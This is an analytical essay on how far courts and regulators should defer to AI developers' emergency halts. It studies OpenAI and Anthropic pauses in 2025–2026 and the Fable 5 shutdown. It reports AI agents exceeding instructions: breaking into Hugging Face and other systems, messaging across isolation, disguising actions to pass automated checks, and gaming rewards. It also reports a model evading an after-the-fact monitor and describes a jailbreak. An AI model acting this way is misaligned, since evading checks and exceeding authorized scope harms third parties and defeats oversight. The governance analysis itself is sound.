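# Emergency halts of AI systems by their developers: how far courts and other reviewers should defer

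## Emergency decisions, reviewers and the meaning of deference

Companies that run artificial intelligence systems for paying customers can usually switch them off or limit what they do at any moment. An emergency decision is a choice to do either, under time pressure and with incomplete facts, to prevent serious harm. Customers who lose money or services may then ask a court, a regulator, an arbitrator or perhaps the company's own board to review the decision. Deference means that the reviewer accepts a decision it might not have made itself, as long as the decision meets a stated minimum standard. The law has not yet settled how much deference an AI developer should get, or from whom.

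Suppose a developer runs a model that hospitals use to sort incoming patients by urgency and banks use to check payments for fraud. At ten in the morning, a security analyst finds that agents running on the model (programs that carry out tasks on their own, with access to other systems) have copied passwords from three customers, one of them a bank. She can't tell whether an intruder has stolen a customer's account or the model has begun to misbehave. The company's engineers think that by noon the agents could use the passwords to move money or alter records. At 11:40 the company switches the model off for everyone and emails its customers at the same time. One hospital sends ambulances elsewhere, and banks delay thousands of payments. On the second day, investigators trace the copying to one stolen account, but the model stays off for five days.

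### What the developer could have done instead

Switching a system off for all its users is a halt. Anything less is a restriction, and the idea that developers should prepare a whole range of restrictions in advance goes back to O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They borrowed their procedure from the way cybersecurity teams respond to intrusions, and sorted the available measures into five groups:

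- Restrictions on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps an allowlist, meaning a list of customers who keep access when everyone else loses it.
- Limits on frequency. It caps the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of end users, or of applications that customers build on the model.
- Restrictions on capabilities or features. It filters outputs, shortens the text the model can handle at once, stops customers from training the model further, or curbs its ability to act without instructions.
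- Restrictions on use. It bans the model from high-stakes work, offers a narrower version, or cuts the model off from tools such as a web browser.
- Shutdown. It withdraws the model from the market, cuts the power, destroys the model, or keeps it off until independent reviewers approve its return.

Developers can combine these measures. The company with two hours could have suspended the three affected customers, or cut every agent off from outside tools while still letting hospitals put questions to the model. It could also have gone back to an earlier version, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists among a provider's responses to an attack. None of these measures works once a developer has published a model for others to download, because it no longer controls who runs the copies.

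Developers have taken milder measures before. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI had blocked users in Italy and had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because it was inaccurate. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also mentions access cut-offs over relatively minor incidents. Written procedures are patchier. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on models in use, found four vendors that partly offered documented ways to slow, suspend or end access.

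O'Brien and colleagues nonetheless expected developers to hesitate. Withdrawing a model breaks the applications that customers have built on it, which damages the developer's reputation. The developer also loses revenue, and customers may switch permanently to a competitor. If a service contract guarantees a minimum running time, the developer risks a breach unless the contract includes an exception. A cautious company also cannot be sure that rivals whose models have the same flaw will be cautious too. These problems grow as more people come to depend on a model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to need either. The forecast rests on incentives and on the experience of product recalls in other industries, but it was persuasive enough for their phrase to reach Congress, where the sponsors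 of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) propose a "graduated deployment-corrections framework".

### Halting, obeying and carrying on

In the two-hour case, a developer chooses to halt its own system. People often confuse this with two other situations, which matters because different people are responsible for the decision in each of the three.

Sometimes a developer halts a system because a government tells it to. On June 12, 2026, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). A reviewer would have to judge the government's order and, separately, the decision to cut off all users, which was Anthropic's own even if it had little choice. A finding that the order was lawful would not by itself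 show that Anthropic had no narrower way to comply.

A developer may also see the warning and keep the system running. This, or at least inaction of some kind, seems to be much more common than a halt. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them. That figure is uncertain because two language models did the first round of coding and the database depends on public reports. It also includes systems that nobody had the means or authority to stop, and a halt early enough to prevent all harm would tend to leave no entry. Even so, anyone drafting a rule of deference should account for inaction, because a law telling courts to respect "a developer's honest safety judgment" would protect the company that left a dangerous model on as well as the company that turned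 it off.

### Standards of review

A standard of review sets how closely a reviewer examines a decision. The five below run from most to least deferential, and the result for the two-hour halt is different under each.

A reviewer looking only for bad faith asks whether the developer honestly acted for the protective purpose it gave. A bank suing over its delayed payments would need to show pretext, meaning that the stated safety reason hid another motive. A message from that morning in which a manager welcomes the chance to escape an unprofitable contract might be enough. Without such evidence, the reviewer upholds all five days of the halt, provided the company honestly continued to fear that other accounts were at risk.

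A rationality test requires more than honesty. The reviewer asks whether a sensible developer could have reached the decision on the evidence without ignoring something obvious or relying on something irrelevant. The first day of the halt is easy to defend because the theft was real, its cause was unknown and there was a noon deadline. The last three days are harder to defend because investigators had found the stolen account by then. If the model stayed off only because nobody had arranged a meeting to restart it, the reviewer would reject that part of the halt.

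If reasonableness means ordinary care, the reviewer compares the developer with a competent one in the same position. That comparison counts against the company because of what it failed to do before ten o'clock. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to agree on backup arrangements with safety-critical customers and to contact those customers first, and the hospital could cite that advice as evidence of competent practice. The reviewer might well accept the decision to halt but fault the company for an email that arrived only as the model went off.

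Proportionality requires that a measure be no broader or longer than the danger calls for. The reviewer checks that the halt had a legitimate aim and could achieve it, then asks whether a milder measure would have worked as well, and finally whether the harm avoided justified the harm done. Here the company has to explain why it didn't just cut the agents off from outside tools. It may reply that it couldn't trust that limit to hold against a model that might be misbehaving. This is a serious answer, but it needs evidence, which the company had only until the second day.

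A reviewer who decides afresh gives the developer's choice no weight. If the reviewer would have suspended only three customers, they find against the halt, however defensible it was. The outcome then depends on which facts the reviewer may use. Many reviewers would also have halted the system if they knew only what the analyst knew at 11:40, but almost none would have done so knowing that one stolen account was to blame.

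The names of these tests can mislead readers from other countries. English judges have traditionally called a government decision "unreasonable" when no sensible authority could have made it, which is the same as the rationality test, whereas in an ordinary negligence suit "reasonable" means careful.

### Immunity, good faith and care

Even the weakest standard of review leaves the reviewer something to check, whereas immunity bars the claim altogether. If legislators protected developers from damages over any safety halt, the bank's suit would fail at the outset, whatever the manager had written that morning. Under bad-faith review, the bank could still try to prove pretext. Immunity also protects the developer from damages without settling whether the halt was justified. A regulator could conclude that the last three days were unjustified, and the hospital would still collect nothing. Immunity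 becomes similar to deferential review when legislators grant it only to developers who act in good faith, because a court then has to examine the developer's honesty.

Good faith means deciding honestly and for the stated protective purpose, so a decision made in good faith can still be wrong or careless. A reviewer who tests only for good faith would miss an executive who panics at a headline and switches off the model without opening the logs. The reviewer would catch an executive who documents a real flaw and follows every internal procedure but pulls the model mainly to hurt a customer that competes with the company.

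A developer can also act with care and still be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that, at one in the morning, begins giving answers unrelated to users' questions. By five the chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, so the leader of the security team consults a written plan and decides alone to shut the model down. Even if the team had misdiagnosed the problem, the plan and the team's checks with customers would count as evidence of care.

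### Who reviews, and what they can order

| Reviewer | What it can order | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's board | A restart, a narrower restriction, a change of managers | It shares the company's financial interests |
| Outside investigator | Usually nothing; it reports, and may publish | It depends on the access the company grants |
| Regulator | Whatever its statute allows, such as restriction, withdrawal or fines | Its powers mostly concern stopping systems |
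| Arbitrator, a private judge whom the contract provides for | Money, and sometimes performance of the contract | It binds only the parties, usually in private |
| Court | Money, an injunction, or cancellation of a government order | It needs a claimant, and a final answer can take years |

Of these reviewers, only the board can reliably restart the model the same afternoon. Outside investigators may soon see more than they have so far, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access and a right to publish. Perez notes that the arrangement is voluntary and based on contract.

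An official who thought the five-day halt excessive would have trouble finding a power to end it, which is the power that matters to the hospital. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but those powers limit a model's availability rather than restore it. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that settles who may authorize a return to service, or on what evidence.

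If the government orders a halt, the developer can ask for a stay, which suspends the order while the court decides the challenge. When the developer halts by its own choice, there is no order to suspend, so a customer has to ask for an injunction restoring access. American courts grant one before trial only if irreparable harm is likely. That requirement favors a hospital over a bank, because money can later compensate for a late payment. A customer who wins such an injunction may still lose the case. LinkedIn, the professional network, blocked a company called hiQ that was using software to collect data from its pages. A court ordered LinkedIn to lift the block, and an appeals court twice agreed. But more than five years after the dispute began, LinkedIn prevailed on its contract terms, and the case ended with a permanent injunction against hiQ.

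### Why defer, and why not

The first reason for deference is speed. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, and no judge can hear argument in that time. Perez concludes that courts and agencies are least equipped to handle a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. The second reason is expertise. A model's developer usually learns what the model can do sooner and more fully than anyone else, and regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to test models. I think the strongest reason is that strict review could make developers hesitate. A developer already loses revenue and customers by halting. If it also expects an outsider to second-guess the decision in hindsight, it has another reason to wait for certainty, and the harm may occur while it waits.

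However, the developer is judging its own case. Perez stresses its legal, financial and reputational interest in keeping the system running. That interest is a strong objection to deferring when a company keeps a system running, but a weaker one when it halts the system at its own expense. A halt can also benefit the developer, if it hurts a rival or ends a bad contract. Such motives are hard to expose because hospitals and banks cannot inspect the model and rely on the provider's account of what went wrong. The expertise that justifies deferring to the developer therefore also lets it conceal a pretext. The developer also has no public mandate to decide which patients wait. For emergency orders by public authorities, Perez would require stated reasons, prompt review and an expiry date, after which the measure ends unless the authority justifies it again. A private company can cause the same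 interruption at a hospital without meeting any of these requirements.

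## OpenAI and Anthropic stop their own systems, 2025–2026

Between April 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or cut back their own systems several times for safety reasons, without a government order like the one that led Anthropic to withdraw two Claude models in June 2026. Only the first stop changed a product the public was using. The later ones interrupted training, testing, internal use or a planned release, so the companies themselves bore most of the burden. Because no hospital or bank lost a service it relied on, the cases can't show how a court would treat such a customer, but they do show how developers make these decisions, what evidence they require before restarting, and how much they let outsiders see.

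### The GPT-4o update and the long-horizon model

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman announced the next day that free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would get it that day.

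ChatGPT kept running throughout, so this was a restriction, not a halt. The decision was also easy because the fault lay in a single update and OpenAI had a working earlier version. OpenAI could therefore act before publishing its fuller analysis on May 2.

A year later OpenAI had a harder problem with a research model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, reports that when employees began using the model, it posted results on a public website although its instructions limited it to an internal channel. On another task it looked for other systems' private answers and disguised what it was doing to get past an automated check. OpenAI paused internal access, then added monitoring that follows the whole course of a task and trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer.

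To decide whether to restore employees' access to the model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. I would not put much weight on this test. OpenAI acknowledged that a replay does not always reproduce the original behavior, and one of the misses it judged minor was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine if the command hadn't timed out. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published its account, and did not say how long the pause had lasted.

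### The pauses after the Hugging Face attack

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI's investigators connected its agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents had been taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16.

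Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had missed a chance to prevent the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorized message board in late May. On July 4, heavy agent activity knocked out a shared internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the May observations were. By July 8 the agents were communicating with one another again, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face.

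OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company began to stop the test runs. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, noted that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had contained the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

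OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time. It described most of them on August 18 in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

- It stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. A limited way to run code came back fairly quickly, and staff then cleared the remaining work case by case.
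- It deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, as OpenAI (2026) reported in an update on July 28.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until August 28.
- It kept many training and testing jobs for Astra, its next major model, on hold until they met stricter security rules. On August 7 it had concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

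It is unclear which danger prompted which pause. OpenAI's August 18 post cited both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. A reviewer looking for pretext would want to know why the explanations differ, but there is little sign of pretext. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered, and the pauses delayed its own research. A company preparing to sell shares might gain from looking careful, but OpenAI was also losing time to Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards.

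OpenAI's posts attribute these decisions to the company as a whole, without naming an executive or committee. They give more detail about future emergencies. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof is therefore on staff who want to continue. The rule covers OpenAI's internal work, where a false alarm delays some research. Applying the same rule to a model that sorts hospital patients would also require a backup plan.

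Most of the evidence for restarting also came from OpenAI. *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) reported that the company had restarted the large training run once new security requirements were in place, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. It also argued that Astra was ready for release. In simulated tests modeled on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra did so in none. These results are directly relevant to the danger, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what result was good enough.

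### The September pause and a shelved release

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching U.S. government websites. Hours later it stopped training its latest models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the known incidents did not appear to expose any non-public information, and OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

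The company later gave a different trigger. Singh's October 23 news report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, relayed OpenAI's explanation that an internal research model had briefly gained limited internet access on September 2. The Press Trust of India had earlier dated the event to September 20. The discrepancy matters to anyone reviewing the decision. If the breach happened on September 20, OpenAI reacted within a week. If it happened on September 2, it came five days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, and the company took about three weeks to announce a general pause.

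OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on October 1, after adding safeguards and cutting frontier training off from the internet. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Their findings suggest that the company's own confidence is a poor substitute for an outside test before work resumes. They don't prove that the restart was premature, since OpenAI may have had other protections around the weak points.

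The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Customers lost nothing they already had, so a reviewer has much less reason to examine that decision closely than one that removes a working service.

### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside company had built the tests and accidentally left them connected to the internet. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident from its own testing.

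Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, that it had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal hacking tests. It had also paused for several weeks the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model trains. The internal tests resumed with stronger isolation and a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside tests resumed under new rules for the organizations that run them. Most training environments were running again, but some remained off until staff could check them by hand or install a better monitor. The pauses did not interrupt Claude's service to customers.

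Anthropic had made two less public stops before these incidents. In February it discarded three days of training of its Mythos Preview model after finding signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments as faulty and returned each to use only after repairing it. Anthropic described both stops only in August, when it had an interest in showing that it took care. Still, they suggest that a developer can act on fairly weak warnings when no customer depends on the system. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which is a problem for any emergency procedure that relies on staff to identify false alarms.

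Anthropic's later investigation gave mixed support for restarting. Its new live monitors reliably caught the kind of behavior seen in the incidents. But a separate monitor that reviews records afterward would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the test as only a simulation. In a simulated version of that incident, two newer models still took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for the model involved. The newer models therefore still had much of the fault when testing resumed, and safety depended on the barriers around them.

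Anthropic had committed to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A reviewer could no longer hold the company to it, and would have to judge each pause, or failure to pause, on its own facts.

### What METR and Redwood examined

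The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident began at OpenAI's request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI set the period under review and on July 29 agreed with the investigators on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had previously proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behavior.

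Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for METR and one for Redwood. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. They read or searched about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved or inspect OpenAI's infrastructure directly. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They warned that they could not rule out deception in its analysis.

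For a thorough investigation, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior and search the training data for similar cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, investigators got extensive records and interviews, but no access to the main model and no chance to study how its training had produced the behavior.

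The investigators published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report, which they had not seen in advance. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators said that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked redaction concerned how the main model was trained and used.

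Even on these terms, the investigation improved on OpenAI's first account. In July the company had said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. An engineer who believed the first account might have concentrated on hiding the solutions, which would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

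But the investigators judged the agents' conduct rather than OpenAI's. Their terms excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The period under review ended on July 13, six days before OpenAI's alarm, so they did not review the decision to stop the tests either. The restart before July 8 fell within the period, but none of their seven questions covered whether it was reasonable. A court applying a test of ordinary care would probably begin with the restart and ask why the May observations had not reached the people who approved it.

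The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent for outside inquiries. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong was less impressed, and argued that a neutral body should have the access and editorial independence of U.S. air-crash investigators, by law if companies won't grant it. The two views are compatible, because voluntary access got researchers into the building within weeks, sooner than a new statute could have, but also let OpenAI choose what they would judge.

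### Committees, embedded evaluators and auditors

In 2024 OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That authority clearly applies to a release such as GPT-6.1 Astra, but less clearly to a training run or a model that customers already use. During the Hugging Face response, OpenAI said that it was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls and their effects, and that it would take its completed review to the committee. These briefings don't show that the committee approved the pauses or tested the case for ending them.

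In September, both companies promised to embed independent evaluators among their staff. This could improve on an investigation that starts after the damage, because the evaluators might see a warning like the one in May in time for someone to act on it. They would need access to incident reports as well as models, and someone senior would have to respond to them. The promise does not give them the power to order a halt or a restart.

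Anthropic's separate agreement with METR goes further than OpenAI's did in July. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators. The agreement led to the discovery of a fourth incident, from January, before METR had reported anything. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR, in a set that its first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It also withdrew its earlier suggestion that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and concluded that the models had acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way.

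By late October, METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI had shifted from reconstructing an attack to looking for weaknesses that could allow another. This is closer to the role of an embedded evaluator, because it tests the company's defenses while the company is still operating.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a White House accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. An auditor could still be useful by checking, for example, whether staff had followed the 30-minute rule, a narrower task than deciding whether the rule was wise or whether a particular pause had lasted too long. The auditor would also need a way to learn of incidents the company had not reported.

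### When the developer decides what to disclose

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents intruded into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI did not learn of the intrusion until August, which points to weak monitoring. It told Australia on September 10. A company needs some time to confirm what happened, but reviewers judging OpenAI's good faith would have to ask what it did in the weeks between learning of the intrusion and reporting it.

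The METR and Redwood investigation was not designed to find such a case, because its terms excluded the question of whether the agents' behavior at Hugging Face was part of a wider pattern. In late July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity of similar severity or scale. Singh reported that by October 23 the company had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents. Those statements do not necessarily conflict, because most of the other incidents may have been minor. Outsiders have to rely on the company's account of that unless the organizations publish their own records.

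Anthropic's disclosures also depended on events outside the company. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the U.S. House, pointed out that Anthropic had begun its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, and that its earliest known incident had by then gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident had gone undetected even longer. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

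Hugging Face was unusual because it noticed the attack, stopped it and told the public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI could limit the outside investigation, but it could no longer keep the incident secret. A less capable victim may not learn of an attack unless the developer discloses it. Unless its own monitoring had caught the intrusion, Australia had no reason before September 10 to search its records, warn patients or ask OpenAI to stop.

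## The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

Most of the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic delayed the companies' own work. But one evening in June 2026, Anthropic switched off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers in response to the Commerce Department's order on foreign nationals.

### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with filters meant to stop it from helping hackers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations that use it to defend software. The launch can't have surprised officials. According to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, the administration already had access to a Mythos model for several weeks and did not prevent the release.

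Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to pull its latest model. A source on Anthropic's side said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. Both models were still running when the deadline passed. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

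The 90 minutes therefore came from an ultimatum given by telephone, hours before the letter, which took effect at once. It is less clear how much Anthropic knew by then. A source told Fortune (2026) that nobody had previously told the company of a national security threat, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account of hours of talks. Fortune later reported that Anthropic responded to the ultimatum by arguing that the weakness was simple and that other models shared it. If so, the company knew by that afternoon which weakness officials had in mind.

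Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) puts the interruption at 18 days, which matches the dates of the two letters. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds it down to two weeks.

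### What the bypass could do

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards through prompting, and used it to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software.

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side on X the next day. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused, Tom's Hardware reported. Sacks said the government had imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks describing the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

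Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. On June 30 Anthropic added something it had left out of its first statement, that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code makes Sacks's alarm easier to understand. But Anthropic said that all eight other models it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to limit what attackers could do.

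Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Anthropic and Sacks could not both be right. Anthropic claimed that the jailbreak was narrow, and Sacks claimed that the company refused to patch it. Both claims could be true, though, because a company that thought a finding trivial might well refuse to withdraw its best product over it. The two accounts conflict more sharply over what officials asked for. Sacks described a choice between a fix and a withdrawal, while Anthropic's source described only a demand to take the models down. If the government did offer the choice, Anthropic's refusal looks worse, because the company later trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. But it could hardly have trained that filter in 90 minutes, and the filter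 also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

A third possible explanation is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026) mentions a report of this in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, but the report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. Such a fear would, however, explain why the government banned foreign users, which is an odd remedy for a jailbreak that an American could use just as well.

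Many security experts took Anthropic's side on the technical question. On June 14, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the order. The signatories included the heads of several security companies. According to SC Media, they called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and said the jailbreak had only enabled the kind of code review that defenders do. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatures on the first evening, and its *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later, as people kept adding their names.

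The letter is good evidence that the skill wasn't unique to Fable 5, since the signatories include people with no obvious reason to favor Anthropic. It doesn't show that the skill is harmless. Krikorian cites a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had an earlier Mythos model and GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated cyberattack. The Mythos model finished it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but both could sometimes carry out a long attack without help.

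Hoefer sets out the two possible answers to the policy question of whether the comparison with other models should have mattered. A government can restrict a model only if the model adds to what adversaries can already do, or it can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, on the ground that an ability can't be recalled once it has spread. Anthropic's defense works only under the first approach. The second is defensible but would cover nearly every advanced model, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict others with similar abilities. Commerce never said which approach it was taking.

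### Anthropic's decision to switch off everyone

Lutnick restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but did not order a general shutdown. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he told Anthropic that until further notice it needed a license to provide either model to any destination abroad or any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a license. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) draws the same distinction between barring foreigners and closing the service. American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have continued using Fable 5, because the export rules don't count them as foreign.

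A customer called Legion LegalTech has nonetheless argued that the shutdown was entirely the government's doing. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and merely obeyed under threat. Legion had a tactical reason to say so, since it was suing the government and needed to trace its loss to the order. An unnamed U.S. official also confirmed that the order's effect was to force a complete shutdown, according to the Financial Times report. But a threat of penalties explains why Anthropic had to cut off foreign users, and some further reason is needed for cutting off the rest. The company's reason was that it could not verify nationality in real time. That claim is plausible for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but Anthropic did have narrower options:

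| Narrower measure | Who would have kept access | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections from abroad | People connecting from the United States | Foreign nationals living there would still get in, and users abroad can disguise their location |
| Ask users to declare their status | Those who said they were citizens or permanent residents | Some would lie, and Anthropic might be liable |
| Let known organizations vouch for their staff | Approved companies and agencies | Anthropic would depend on their records |
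| Check identity documents | Individuals who passed | It takes time to set up and collects sensitive data |
| Send cybersecurity requests to an older model | Everyone | It would reduce the danger but still breach the order |

The last option shows that Anthropic had to choose the measure that best satisfied the order rather than the one that best reduced the risk. The company already had filters that could divert suspicious requests, and stricter filters would have dealt with the danger that officials described. But they would not have satisfied the order, which covered every use of the models, even a foreigner asking for help with a recipe.

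This also affects the test of good faith, because Anthropic did not say it halted Fable 5 to protect anyone. It said publicly that the model was about as risky as models already on the market and that the government had misunderstood. A law that protected a developer's honest safety judgment would therefore not cover this halt, and might count against Anthropic, because its honest judgment was that the model should stay on. A reviewer would instead have to ask whether Anthropic honestly believed it had to shut the model down completely to obey the government.

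Anthropic probably acted for the reason it gave. A possible ulterior motive was to turn an order against foreigners into a national grievance by cutting off Americans too, which would put pressure on the government to retreat. The shutdown had that effect, but there is no evidence that Anthropic intended it, and the interruption badly hurt the company. Only weeks earlier, it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $900 billion. It also left its other models running, which it might not have done if it wanted to cause as much disruption as possible.

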